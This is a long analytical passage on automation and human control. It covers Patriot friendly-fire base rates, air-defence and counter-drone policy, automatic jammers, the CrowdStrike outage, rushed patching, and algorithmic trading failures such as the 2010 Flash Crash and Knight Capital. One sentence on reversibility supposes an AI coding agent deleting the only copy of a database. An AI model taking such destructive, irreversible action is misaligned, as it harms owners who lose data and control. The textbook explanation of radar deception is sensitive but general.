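The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) during the 30 days of war that the Defense Science Board examined. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in that time, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile.

Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights put the risk to a friendly flight at about 0.005 per cent. But American Patriots made only eleven engagements, so the chance that a given engagement was a mistake was 18 per cent. The second figure matters more to an operator looking at a symbol and deciding whether to believe it.

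The gap between them comes from the rarity of real threats. Let A be the number of friendly flights, e the chance of shooting at any one of them, T the number of real missiles and d the chance of engaging each. The share of engagements that are wrong is then

eA / (eA + dT).

For 2003, eA is 2 and dT is 9, which gives 2/11. In the table, e and A stay the same and only the number of real missiles changes.

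| Real missiles engaged | Wrong engagements | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 9 (as in 2003) | 2 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 900 | 2 | 0.2% |

The machine recognises friendly aircraft equally well in every row. Trusting it looks sensible under a barrage of hundreds of missiles, but is dangerous on a quiet night when many aircraft are coming home. With only nine real missiles, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights, some 22 times lower than its actual rate, to bring the share of wrong engagements down to 1 per cent.

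These figures are rough because they rest on only two errors. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in 6,000 flights to one in 170,000. The number of flights is also a crude measure of exposure, since some aircraft never came near a Patriot and others passed several. The board estimated that the 60 or so batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was far smaller.

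Of the ten targets that Patriot labelled ballistic missiles, nine were ballistic missiles. The only target it labelled an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case proves little, but the British inquiry also found fault with the criteria for that label, saying they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Criteria that cover every anti-radiation missile in the world will mislabel many friendly aircraft in a war where the enemy fires few or none of these missiles.

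Firing can be the right choice even with an 18 per cent error rate. By the same calculation as for a ship's gun, if a missile would kill 20 people and a mistaken shot would kill an aircrew of two, firing is the better choice once the chance of a real missile passes about 9 per cent. The stronger criticism is that crews relied on a label that was probably less accurate than they had been led to think, and fired without making checks they might have had time for.

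### How the Air Force took authority back

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. This reduced Patriot's delegated authority but not its technical capabilities. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

People took back the decision to fire even though they could not make it any faster than before. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission, so the new rule largely took Patriot out of use. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Speed had been a reason to delegate only while commanders feared missiles more than shooting down friendly aircraft. They had evidently decided that shooting down another one was worse than letting a missile through,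 and the risk from missiles was easier to accept late in a war they were winning.

The Army also began teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its labels, but training did not get much longer. In 2006 the Army tested new software and a new command post meant to give decision-makers a fuller picture of the airspace. Hawley reported that mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test.

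Hawley would keep automatic mode, because operators who insist on judging each missile in a saturation attack may be overwhelmed. Distrusting the machine is then as dangerous as trusting it too much in other situations. He wants crews expert enough to tell which situation they are in, but he also says that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, which makes his remedy hard to carry out.

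### Do limits set in advance count as control?

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that Patriot is a typical case rather than an unusually bad one. They catalogued the automatic features of 28 air defence systems from several countries (11 close-in weapons, 11 area defences and 6 systems against ballistic missiles). They also studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft, including the one involved in the loss of Iran Air Flight 655. Many of the close-in weapons can go from detecting a target to firing at it in about six seconds, and Bode and Watts doubt that a person can deliberate in that time.

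Over several decades, militaries handed one task after another to machines and moved operators from controlling weapons to watching them. No government announced that having a few seconds to use a veto was an acceptable role for a human. But Bode and Watts argue that because so many armed forces worked this way, it became an unspoken norm, or shared idea of what is appropriate. They say this norm could undermine the talks on autonomous weapons that states have held at the United Nations since 2014.

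The catalogue is limited evidence for this, because it draws on public sources such as manufacturers' brochures, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that the real capabilities and the rules for using them are often secret. We can't infer from a six-second reaction time in automatic mode how often commanders use that mode. The four case studies are all failures, so we can't judge from them how well supervision usually works. Hawley offers more direct support. American air defences had worked for about 20 years under a requirement of "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and in his experience officials considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the console. But the Air Force's decision in 2003 shows that practice can also move back towards human control after people die.

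Others reply that people exercise control by setting limits beforehand on target, place and time, as a ship's captain does with rules for an automatic mode, so the seconds before firing matter much less. Bode and Watts acknowledge that people usually defend such systems this way, and that some have regarded Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, as unproblematic. But they argue that control at the moment of use is decisive, and that an operator must understand how the system chooses targets, know what is happening around it and be able to question its choice.

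The Tornado case supports the reply in part. A narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile, or a safe corridor for returning aircraft, might well have saved the crew without giving the soldiers any more time. The limits were a form of human control, and people had set them badly. Better limits would have helped the F/A-18 less, because interference had created a track that looked like a permitted target. The failure there was that the officer giving the order apparently didn't understand what the system would do next. Such understanding is the first of Bode and Watts's conditions. So limits can replace judgment at the moment of firing only where nearly everything that falls within them is a real target, and where someone knows what the machine will do when something isn't.

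### Missile and drone defence in 2025 and 2026

Friendly fire by air defences has continued. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing another. In a report published a year later, Navy investigators called the shootdown entirely avoidable and blamed rushed training, failed equipment and poor communication (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*). On 2 March 2026, early in the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, but all six aircrew survived (Abraham, *Iran war*).

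It is unclear how much of the Kuwaiti decision a machine made. People also make this mistake without a missile battery's computer prompting them. On 4 December 2026 another American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026). In September 2025 Danish soldiers at a training range fired 43 shots at what they took for a drone. New evidence suggests that it may have been a passenger plane, according to sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026). Unexplained drones had alarmed the country, but airliners are far more common over Denmark than hostile drones, so the arithmetic behind Patriot's errors also applies to a soldier with a rifle.

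Today's missile batteries therefore still need operators who know which friendly aircraft are nearby and who will question the system's label for a target when it doesn't fit. They need working links to other units as well as training to do this.

Automatic guns used against drones need a slightly different kind of supervision. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 40 seconds to cover two kilometres. If the gun needs six seconds to react, the operator has 34 seconds to approve the shot, which is enough for a real decision. If ten drones arrive together, the operator has only about three seconds for each. The operator is then more useful beforehand, deciding where the gun may point and for how long, and keeping helicopters and airliners out of that space.

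Interceptors in orbit would leave even less time for a person to decide. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on space-based weapons that could hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. For a long-range missile with solid fuel, this phase lasts roughly three minutes. If sensors took 45 seconds to confirm the launch and the interceptor needed 100 seconds to arrive, 35 seconds would be left for the decision. In that time an official could do little more than confirm an earlier choice about which launches, from which places, to treat as attacks. A rocket carrying a satellite can look much like a missile at first, so the official would also need to know about planned space launches.

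American counter-drone policy now puts more weight on the danger of acting too late. A Pentagon memorandum of 28 September 2026 told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). It is also meant to cut the approval time for software for tested systems from months to days or weeks. A corrected version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

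As reported, the memo covers approvals to buy, field and use these weapons. It doesn't specify whether a soldier or a computer decides to fire, so it adds no duties for the operator at the console, and its effect on operators is likely to be indirect. Officials who must explain every refusal will probably refuse less often, and crews may receive new systems sooner, with less time to learn how they fail. The memo keeps safety reviews and has the task force collect information on hazards, but the protection these provide depends on what officials do with the results. The Army had test evidence of Patriot's mislabelling before 2003 and still sent the system to war.

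## Perceived non-lethality in electronic warfare and cyber defence

The Air Force stopped letting Patriot crews decide when to fire after two mistaken shots killed three people. Automatic jammers are far less restricted. American combat aircraft have carried them since the 1960s, and pilots still don't approve each response. The obvious explanation is that a jammer seems unable to kill anyone. It only sends out radio waves, and if it responds to the wrong radar, somebody loses the radar picture for a few seconds. Companies let security software block network traffic and change files on their computers for much the same reason.

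Electronic warfare and cyber defence can contribute to deaths, usually far from the people who switched the systems on. People may therefore delegate these functions because they do little harm, or because the harm is hard to see.

### Non-lethal, non-kinetic and aimed at materiel

The Pentagon's directive has only one exemption that lets a weapon work without a supervisor. The weapon must be non-lethal, non-kinetic and used against materiel, and people often treat these three conditions as one. "Non-lethal" means that the designers intend to avoid killing, "non-kinetic" describes the means, and "against materiel" describes the target. A weapon can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

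| Example | Designed not to kill | No projectile or blast | Aimed at equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber bullet fired at a rioter | Yes | No | No |
| Poison gas released on troops | No | Yes | No |
| Phalanx gun firing at a missile | No | No | Yes |
| Laser that briefly dazzles a driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Net fired at a boat's propeller | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack meant to kill patients by stopping ventilators | No | Yes | Yes |
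| Jamming of a radar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ventilator attack is meant to kill, even though it involves no explosion and directly affects only machines. An attack's means and target are therefore poor guides to its lethality.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), known as Directive 3000.03E, defines non-lethal weapons as those designed and mainly used to incapacitate people or equipment immediately while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. The directive states that these weapons do not eliminate those risks entirely. It also lists making lethal weapons more effective among their possible benefits, so a device can be officially non-lethal and still help to kill someone.

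### How an automatic jammer works

A jammer that protects an aircraft repeats a short cycle:

1. Receive. Antennas pick up radar pulses, and the receiver measures their frequency, length, spacing and direction.
2. Classify. The computer compares these measurements with a library of known radars. It also estimates what the radar is doing, since a radar guiding a missile is more urgent than one searching the sky.
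3. Choose a technique. The library pairs each type of radar with one or more responses.
4. Transmit. The jammer sends noise to drown the echo from the aircraft, or false echoes to mislead the radar.
5. Check the effect. The jammer pauses briefly to listen. If the radar is still tracking the aircraft, it tries something else.

A common deception exploits how radars measure distance. A radar times the echo of its own pulse, and the distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, or 150 metres for each microsecond. A jammer on the aircraft copies the pulse and sends back a stronger version, first at the same time as the real echo and then slightly later with each pulse. The radar follows the stronger signal. Once the extra delay reaches 10 microseconds, the radar places the aircraft 1.5 kilometres farther away than it is. The jammer then stops transmitting, and the radar has to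 start searching again.

Noise jamming becomes less effective as the aircraft approaches the radar, which is why the last step matters. The radar's signal has to travel out and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the jammer's signal travels one way and weakens with the square. The ratio of jamming to echo is therefore proportional to the square of the distance, and it falls by three-quarters when the aircraft halves its distance from the radar. At close enough range, the radar can detect the aircraft despite the noise.

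No person could approve each of a jammer's responses to a radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second, so speed alone would be reason enough to automate the jammer. Perceived non-lethality helps more to explain why people supervise it so loosely. A ship's crew watches its Phalanx gun because a mistaken burst can kill, but a pilot can mostly ignore the jammer. If the jammer misleads a friendly radar, the radar's operators may lose track of an aircraft for a while and never learn why.

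People make their decisions about jamming well before the jammer responds to a radar. Analysts on the ground decide which radars belong in its library and which response suits each one, and the aircrew decides when to turn it on.

### Jammers that learn

A library of known radar signals works badly against a signal that isn't in it. Modern radars can change their pulses in software, so one radar may emit many different signals, including some reserved for wartime. Engineers have traditionally recorded the new signal, studied it at home and sent out an updated library, which can take weeks or months.

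A "cognitive" jammer is meant to do some of this work in flight. It groups unfamiliar pulses, infers what the radar is probably doing, tries a technique and measures whether the radar's behaviour changes, then favours the techniques that worked. Analysts therefore make a much less specific decision beforehand. They set the goal and the limits within which the machine may experiment, rather than choosing a response to a known radar.

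DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme on jammers that learn to disrupt communications in 2010 and one on jammers that learn to counter radars in 2012. Secrecy makes it hard to establish how much of this technology is in service in 2026, and prototypes are much better documented than use in combat. American F-15E fighters based in Britain began to receive a new digital jamming system, EPAWSS, in January 2025. The Air Force had asked companies in 2021 how they might add cognitive functions to it, but public descriptions do not make clear how much the fielded version learns.

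Learning also makes testing harder. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons provides for further tests of each new operating state, as the department's test director requires. A jammer that changes its behaviour during a flight could enter a state that nobody has tested. The exemption for non-lethal force removes the senior review but not the duty to test, which may be the harder requirement for a learning jammer to meet.

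### What the directives say about electronic attack

The Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons allowed them to use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and gave "some forms of electronic attack" as its example. The 2023 version keeps the rule but omits the example. Both versions require such force to comply with Directive 3000.03E, the policy on non-lethal weapons.

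That policy excludes most of what people mean by jamming, because it does not apply to listed electronic warfare capabilities, including radio-frequency countermeasures, electromagnetic deception, interference and jamming. Read literally, the exemption therefore points to a policy that does not cover an ordinary jammer.

A summary from the time, the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives*, said that the policy does not apply to electronic warfare capabilities. The policy's actual exclusion is a little narrower. It covers "specific" capabilities, and its list does not mention directed energy, such as a microwave beam that stalls a vehicle's engine. Such devices may be among the "some forms" the drafters had in mind in 2012.

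The mismatch could also have begun as an editing accident. The directive on autonomy dates from November 2012, five months before Directive 3000.03E. The copy that cites 3000.03E includes administrative changes made in 2017, which updated titles and references. The original presumably cited the 1996 policy that 3000.03E replaced. But the 2023 version kept the reference, so an accident cannot fully explain the mismatch.

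Officials could decide that a jammer fails the exemption and needs senior review. They could instead follow the flow chart in the 2023 directive, whose only test is whether a weapon applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, and which does not mention the other policy. Or they could decide that a jammer protecting its own aircraft is not a weapon system, so the directive on autonomy doesn't apply. The flow chart probably comes closest to what the drafters wanted. But the text has left the basic question of how to treat jammers open for years, and officials would probably have settled it sooner if it had been about guns.

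### Harm from attacks on equipment

Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for radars and dives onto them, meets only one of the three conditions. Its target is equipment, but it carries high explosive and was designed to destroy. A Harpy that hits a radar can kill the crew and anyone beside it. Its seeker can recognise the signal of a particular kind of radar, but the signal does not reveal who is in the control cabin or living nearby.

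Israel sold Harpy drones to China in the 1990s. When the United States objected in 2004 to Israel upgrading them, it was concerned about China's military strength, not about the drones choosing their own targets. One sale is limited evidence, but it fits a wider habit of describing an attack by its intended target. People who would object to a drone that targets soldiers may accept one that targets radars, even when both would kill the same soldiers.

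Jamming can also help a weapon kill. The ship whose radar could detect a sea-skimming missile 28 kilometres away had 83 seconds to order the gun into action. If jamming hides the same missile until it is 5 kilometres away, the crew has about 8 seconds. If the missile then kills sailors, the crew might have stopped it without the jamming.

One reply is that letting a machine jam is not the same as letting it kill, because someone else decides to launch the missile. This is fair when a commander plans the whole attack and approves the launch, but not when the machine jams the wrong target. An automatic jammer might mistake a friendly warship's radar for a hostile one while an enemy missile is on its way. If the jamming lets the missile hit, no friendly commander has chosen that result.

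Interference with satellite navigation puts bystanders at risk. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so weak on arrival that a modest transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them so that receivers calculate false positions (spoofing). Armies do this partly to divert drones and guided bombs, but airliners use the same signals to navigate.

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported that events in which aircraft lost the GPS signal rose by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. Sweden's transport agency recorded 733 cases of interference from January to 28 August 2025, against 55 in all of 2023. In spring 2024 Finnair stopped flying to Tartu in Estonia for about a month because approaches to the airport depended on GPS. These figures count disruptions and are a poor measure of how often anyone came close to an accident.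 Better reporting may also account for part of the rise.

Most flights cope, because crews can fall back on inertial sensors, ground beacons and air traffic control. Spoofing is more troublesome than a loss of signal because it can corrupt the aircraft's clock and set off false warnings that the ground is close. Crews who hear many false warnings may learn to ignore a real one.

On 25 December 2024, the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines jet reported losing GPS near Grozny, in Russia. Russian air defences then damaged the aircraft, and 38 of the 67 people aboard died when it crashed in Kazakhstan. The missile caused those deaths far more directly than the jamming did, though losing GPS made the crew's approach harder and may have kept the aircraft in danger for longer. It would be hard to say how much the jamming was to blame, as is usually the case when jamming contributes to harm.

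Many of these transmitters broadcast over an area once someone turns them on and do not select targets. Their use is therefore better evidence of how governments perceive jamming than of how far they trust machines. Governments evidently treat jamming as a mild measure even when thousands of civilians fly through the affected areas.

### Automatic blocking and updating

Cyber defence also combines great speed with apparently minor harm. A web application firewall, for instance, is software that checks each request to a website against rules describing known attacks and blocks any match before it reaches the site. The whole process takes milliseconds.

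Vendors now often write and switch on the rules as well. In October 2026 Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, turned on default protection against newly found flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, before the flaws became public (Cloudflare, 2026). Customers could hardly have approved this specific protection, since the flaws were still secret. A month later the company blocked attacks on a flaw in software written in Ruby, another programming language, for all its customers, including those on free plans.

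A false action here means turning away a legitimate visitor. If a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 100,000, a site with ten million harmless requests a day would reject 100. Most of the people affected would try again or go elsewhere, and the site's owner might never hear about it.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves cyberspace capabilities to other policies, but this doesn't prove that officials think they are harmless. Its policy on non-lethal weapons also excludes cyber operations. Neither directive applies to a private company's security software, where contracts and settings mostly limit what a vendor may change.

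### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. New versions of Falcon go through extensive tests and a staged release, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also updates Falcon with Rapid Response Content, data files that describe suspicious behaviour. It sent these files to customers' machines without a staged release and without letting customers delay them.

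According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file of this second kind at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. A bug in the automatic checker let the file through. Earlier files of the same type had worked, which added to the company's confidence. When Falcon loaded the new file, Falcon tried to read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows.

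CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then. Withdrawing the file did not fix them, and someone had to repair each one by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that on 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of the level before the update.

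CrowdStrike said it needed rapid updates to keep up with new threats. But this file was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and the company's account mentions no attack that the file had to stop that morning. A delay of an hour or two would probably have done little harm. If the company had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited, roughly 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

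The CrowdStrike outage affected machines in hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) looked for hospital systems that had stopped responding over the internet. They found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data, or 34 per cent. They classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as directly involved in patient care, including access to scans and fetal monitoring systems. Most of the hospital services whose downtime they could measure recovered within six hours, but about 8 per cent were out for more than two days.

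These numbers do not show whether any patient died or was harmed. The harm may have been small, since a system that cannot be reached from outside the hospital may still work inside it, and staff can often fall back on paper. All the hospitals in the study used the same brand of records software, so the proportion might differ elsewhere. Tully and colleagues could do the study only because they were already scanning hospital networks for signs of ransomware. They knew of no public health system that tracks such failures.

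### Rushed patches in November 2026

AI has increased the pressure to update quickly. A patch corrects a flaw, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old code with the new. Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using AI to make this comparison (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). The faster attackers can turn a patch into a working attack, the less time everyone else has to test the patch before installing it.

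AI is also finding more flaws to patch. Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in identifying the PHP problem in October. Urgent calls to update followed. On 17 November the internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed during what the agency called "scheduled routine maintenance". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems had not come back up as expected after PHP patching.

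Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that a source had confirmed Clayton's explanation. The NSA closed its campus to most employees that evening, though the source insisted that classified national security work continued. Matishak also wrote that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability, so the link between AI and the outage is plausible but unconfirmed.

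The link is weaker for the other outages that month. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks also tied their failures to hurried repairs of AI-found flaws. But JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. A separate network malfunction grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours.

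There is no sign that a machine decided by itself to patch the NSA's network. The case is still relevant because defenders under this much time pressure have a strong reason to stop asking for approval before each update. They can count the attacks they fear more easily than the outages their updates might cause.

### Low lethality or low visibility

Most of these functions combine low direct lethality with low visibility, so it takes unusual cases to separate the effects of the two. One such case is a machine that stuns people without killing them. Its effects are mild but visible, and the Pentagon's exemption for non-lethal force doesn't cover it because its targets are people. Low lethality alone is evidently not enough for an exemption. The reason may be less the visibility of the machine's effects than a belief that no machine should choose a person to hurt, however mildly.

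Interference with satellite navigation can endanger many lives but rarely causes a death that anyone can trace to it. Governments have kept using it even as reports of disruption multiplied. But they may care more about stopping drones than about the safety of other countries' airliners, so this case is only modest evidence that the visibility of deaths affects their decisions.

CrowdStrike offers a better comparison, because its method of delivering rapid updates was as risky on 18 July 2024 as on 19 July, when the harm became visible. Within days the company promised to release such updates in stages and to give customers more control over when and where they arrived. It did not promise that a person at each customer would approve every update. The Air Force had gone further after the Patriot shootdowns and required permission for every shot. Visible harm led people to take back some authority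 in both cases, and they took back much more when someone had died.

These functions therefore seem to be lightly supervised more because their harm is hard to see than because their lethality is low. Lethality affects how strongly people react once they see the harm. The harm has to be visible to the people who delegate the function. The crew of a radar hit by a Harpy can see the explosion, but they have no say in how the Harpy's owner uses it. By the same reasoning, a regular count of patients harmed by failed updates could make hospitals more cautious about automatic updating, even if the updates failed no more often than before.

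## Reversibility and algorithmic trading

Stopping a machine does not undo what it has already done. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but people then spent days repairing the computers it had crashed. An exchange can cancel a mistaken trade, whereas nobody can call back a missile that has hit an aircraft, so share trading is often considered safe to automate. But in 2012 a faulty program cost an American trading firm about $460 million in 45 minutes, and the exchanges let nearly all of its trades stand.

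### Four things called reversible

People call an action reversible when any of four things is possible, and each depends on somebody able to do it in time.

| What is possible | Example in share trading | Who does it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing the action | Cancelling a trade made at an absurd price | The exchange, under its rules | Usually minutes to hours |
| Compensating the loss | Paying a customer for a broker's mistake | The firm at fault | Days to years |
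| Capping the loss in advance | Refusing further orders once a firm reaches its limit | The broker's software, using a limit that staff set earlier | Before the order leaves |
| Halting the process | Pausing trade in a share whose price is collapsing | The exchange, or the firm's own staff | Seconds if automatic, much longer by hand |

Strictly speaking, only undoing reverses a mistake. Compensation leaves the mistake in place and shifts the loss to someone else, while caps and halts only keep it from growing. A system can also have some of these four safeguards and lack others. Nobody can undo a burst from a ship's gun, but the magazine limits it to about 21 seconds. If an AI coding agent deletes the only copy of a database, nobody can restore it, but the owner could have limited the damage by restricting the agent's access.

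### How trading passed from people to programs

Until the 1970s, traders in New York bought and sold shares by agreeing on a price with each other on the exchange floor. In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange began sending small orders to the floor electronically, and in the 1980s large investors used computers to trade baskets of shares at once. People on the floor still completed most of those trades.

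The electronic order book removed the need for them. It lists offers to buy and sell, and when a new order matches one of them, the exchange's computer completes the trade. The best-priced offers trade first, and offers at the same price trade in order of arrival.

That last rule makes a lead of even a few microseconds (millionths of a second) valuable. Suppose a trader is offering 1,000 shares at $10.00 when news raises their value to $10.02. The first rival to react can buy them all and gain $20 at the trader's expense, unless the trader cancels the offer before then.

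Futures on American share indices trade in Chicago, and the computers of the main share exchanges are in New Jersey, roughly 1,200 kilometres away. A signal takes about 6 milliseconds to cover that distance through glass fibre and about 4 through the air, so trading firms built chains of microwave towers to save 2 milliseconds. A person needs around 200 milliseconds just to react to a flash of light.

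Regulators contributed to the shift to automated trading. In 2001 American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which cut the profit that human dealers made on each trade. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that stop one exchange from trading at a worse price than another is showing. The rules protect only offers that a computer can accept immediately, so an exchange that relied on people to answer orders risked losing business. According to an SEC review from January 2010, the New York Stock Exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to complete a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009.

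A warship's crew has little time to act because missiles are fast, whereas traders have little time only because other traders are fast. If every firm had to wait a second, companies could still raise money and savers could still buy shares.

### What a trading program decides

Two common types of trading program differ in how much people leave to them. An execution algorithm carries out a person's decision, such as to sell a million shares by the end of the day. It chooses when to sell, in what amounts and on which exchange. A market-making algorithm also decides whether to trade. It continually offers to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it, and changes or cancels its offers as the market moves.

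Staff set the program's limits beforehand. These normally include which shares it may trade, the largest single order, the largest total holding, how far an order's price may be from the latest price, and how much the program may lose before it has to stop. Since nobody reviews individual orders, people control the program mostly through these limits.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within about 20 minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their staffs published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* within two weeks and a final report that September. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and the final report begins with a popular one, the E-mini, which follows the S&P 500 index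 of large American companies:

1. At 2:32 p.m., in a market already nervous about Greek debt, a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its execution algorithm aimed to make up 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
2. High-frequency firms bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
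3. All this reselling raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster, although few lasting buyers had appeared.
4. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when it resumed, and then began to rise.
5. Many firms' programs had meanwhile stopped trading in individual shares because prices were moving so sharply. Some orders to sell met only "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a cent that nobody expected to use.

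The third step was a design error that a person could have found in advance. If 40,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume sells 3,600 in the next. If traders then resell the same contracts to each other and the volume doubles, it sells 7,200, even though demand has not grown. The algorithm followed its instructions, but its users had left out the most important limit. An instruction to stop once the price had fallen by, say, 2 per cent would have broken the cycle.

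How much of the crash this one seller caused is disputed. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, said four days later that its markets had worked properly and that it had found no trading there that contributed to the fall in shares. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake sell orders that had added to the selling pressure that day.

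The pause is easier to assess. According to IFM (2011), a training institute for the futures industry, traders could enter, change or cancel orders for five seconds, but the exchange would not complete any. The pause was meant to keep the fall from triggering stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level, because those sales would have pushed the price down further. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening, so any benefit came mostly from letting buy orders collect. The pause also started automatically.

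By 3:00 p.m. the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was 4.26 per cent below the previous day's close, and it ended the day down 3.20 per cent, according to the SEC. Some individual shares had fallen much further. Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, was at one point down about 36 per cent.

### Which trades the exchanges cancelled

The SEC reported that, as the markets closed, officials from the share exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60 per cent or more away from those just before the plunge. According to the final joint report, there were more than 20,000 such trades, in over 300 shares and funds. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

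The exchanges had chosen the 60 per cent threshold that afternoon. In an event of this size, their rules let them cancel trades at least 10 per cent away, but also let them set a higher threshold. In their later proposal for clearer rules, published in the Federal Register as *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010), the exchanges conceded that the process had not looked clear or transparent to outsiders and had added to the confusion.

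A fixed threshold can treat similar trades very differently. If a share stood at $40 at 2:40 p.m., someone who sold it at $15, or 62.5 per cent down, got it back, while someone who sold at $17, or 57.5 per cent down, permanently lost $23 a share. Buyers could also lose money, because anyone who bought at $15 and resold at $35 would have the purchase cancelled but not the sale, and would have to buy a share at the recovered price to deliver it. Exchanges cancel trades sparingly because doing so takes something from one party to restore it to the other. Traders who fear that exchanges will cancel their purchases also have less reason to buy in a crash, when buyers are most needed.

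The futures exchange cancelled no trades that day. It had paused trading before prices became absurd, while the share exchanges had no shared automatic pause for single shares and had to cancel trades afterwards. The comparison isn't exact, because the E-mini is a single contract with many traders and some of the affected shares had few. Still, it suggests that pausing trading early can make cancellations unnecessary.

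### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later the market recovered quickly from another faulty program, but Knight Capital, the firm that ran it, did not. Knight handled around a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) begins with code that the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The code split a customer's order into many small ones and was supposed to stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted how many shares had been traded, and did not test whether the old code still worked without it.

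In July 2012 Knight set out to install new software on eight servers, but a technician missed one and no one checked. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the old code, but the firm had not designed these as warnings and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and began sending out small orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes it made some 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without having them. While looking for the cause, its technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old code there too.

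Knight's staff had forty-five minutes, far longer than any missile crew gets, but like the Patriot crews, they couldn't see what the machine was doing well enough to act. Soon after the market opened, they noticed a large holding building up in one account, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. They also had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

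Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within about one second.

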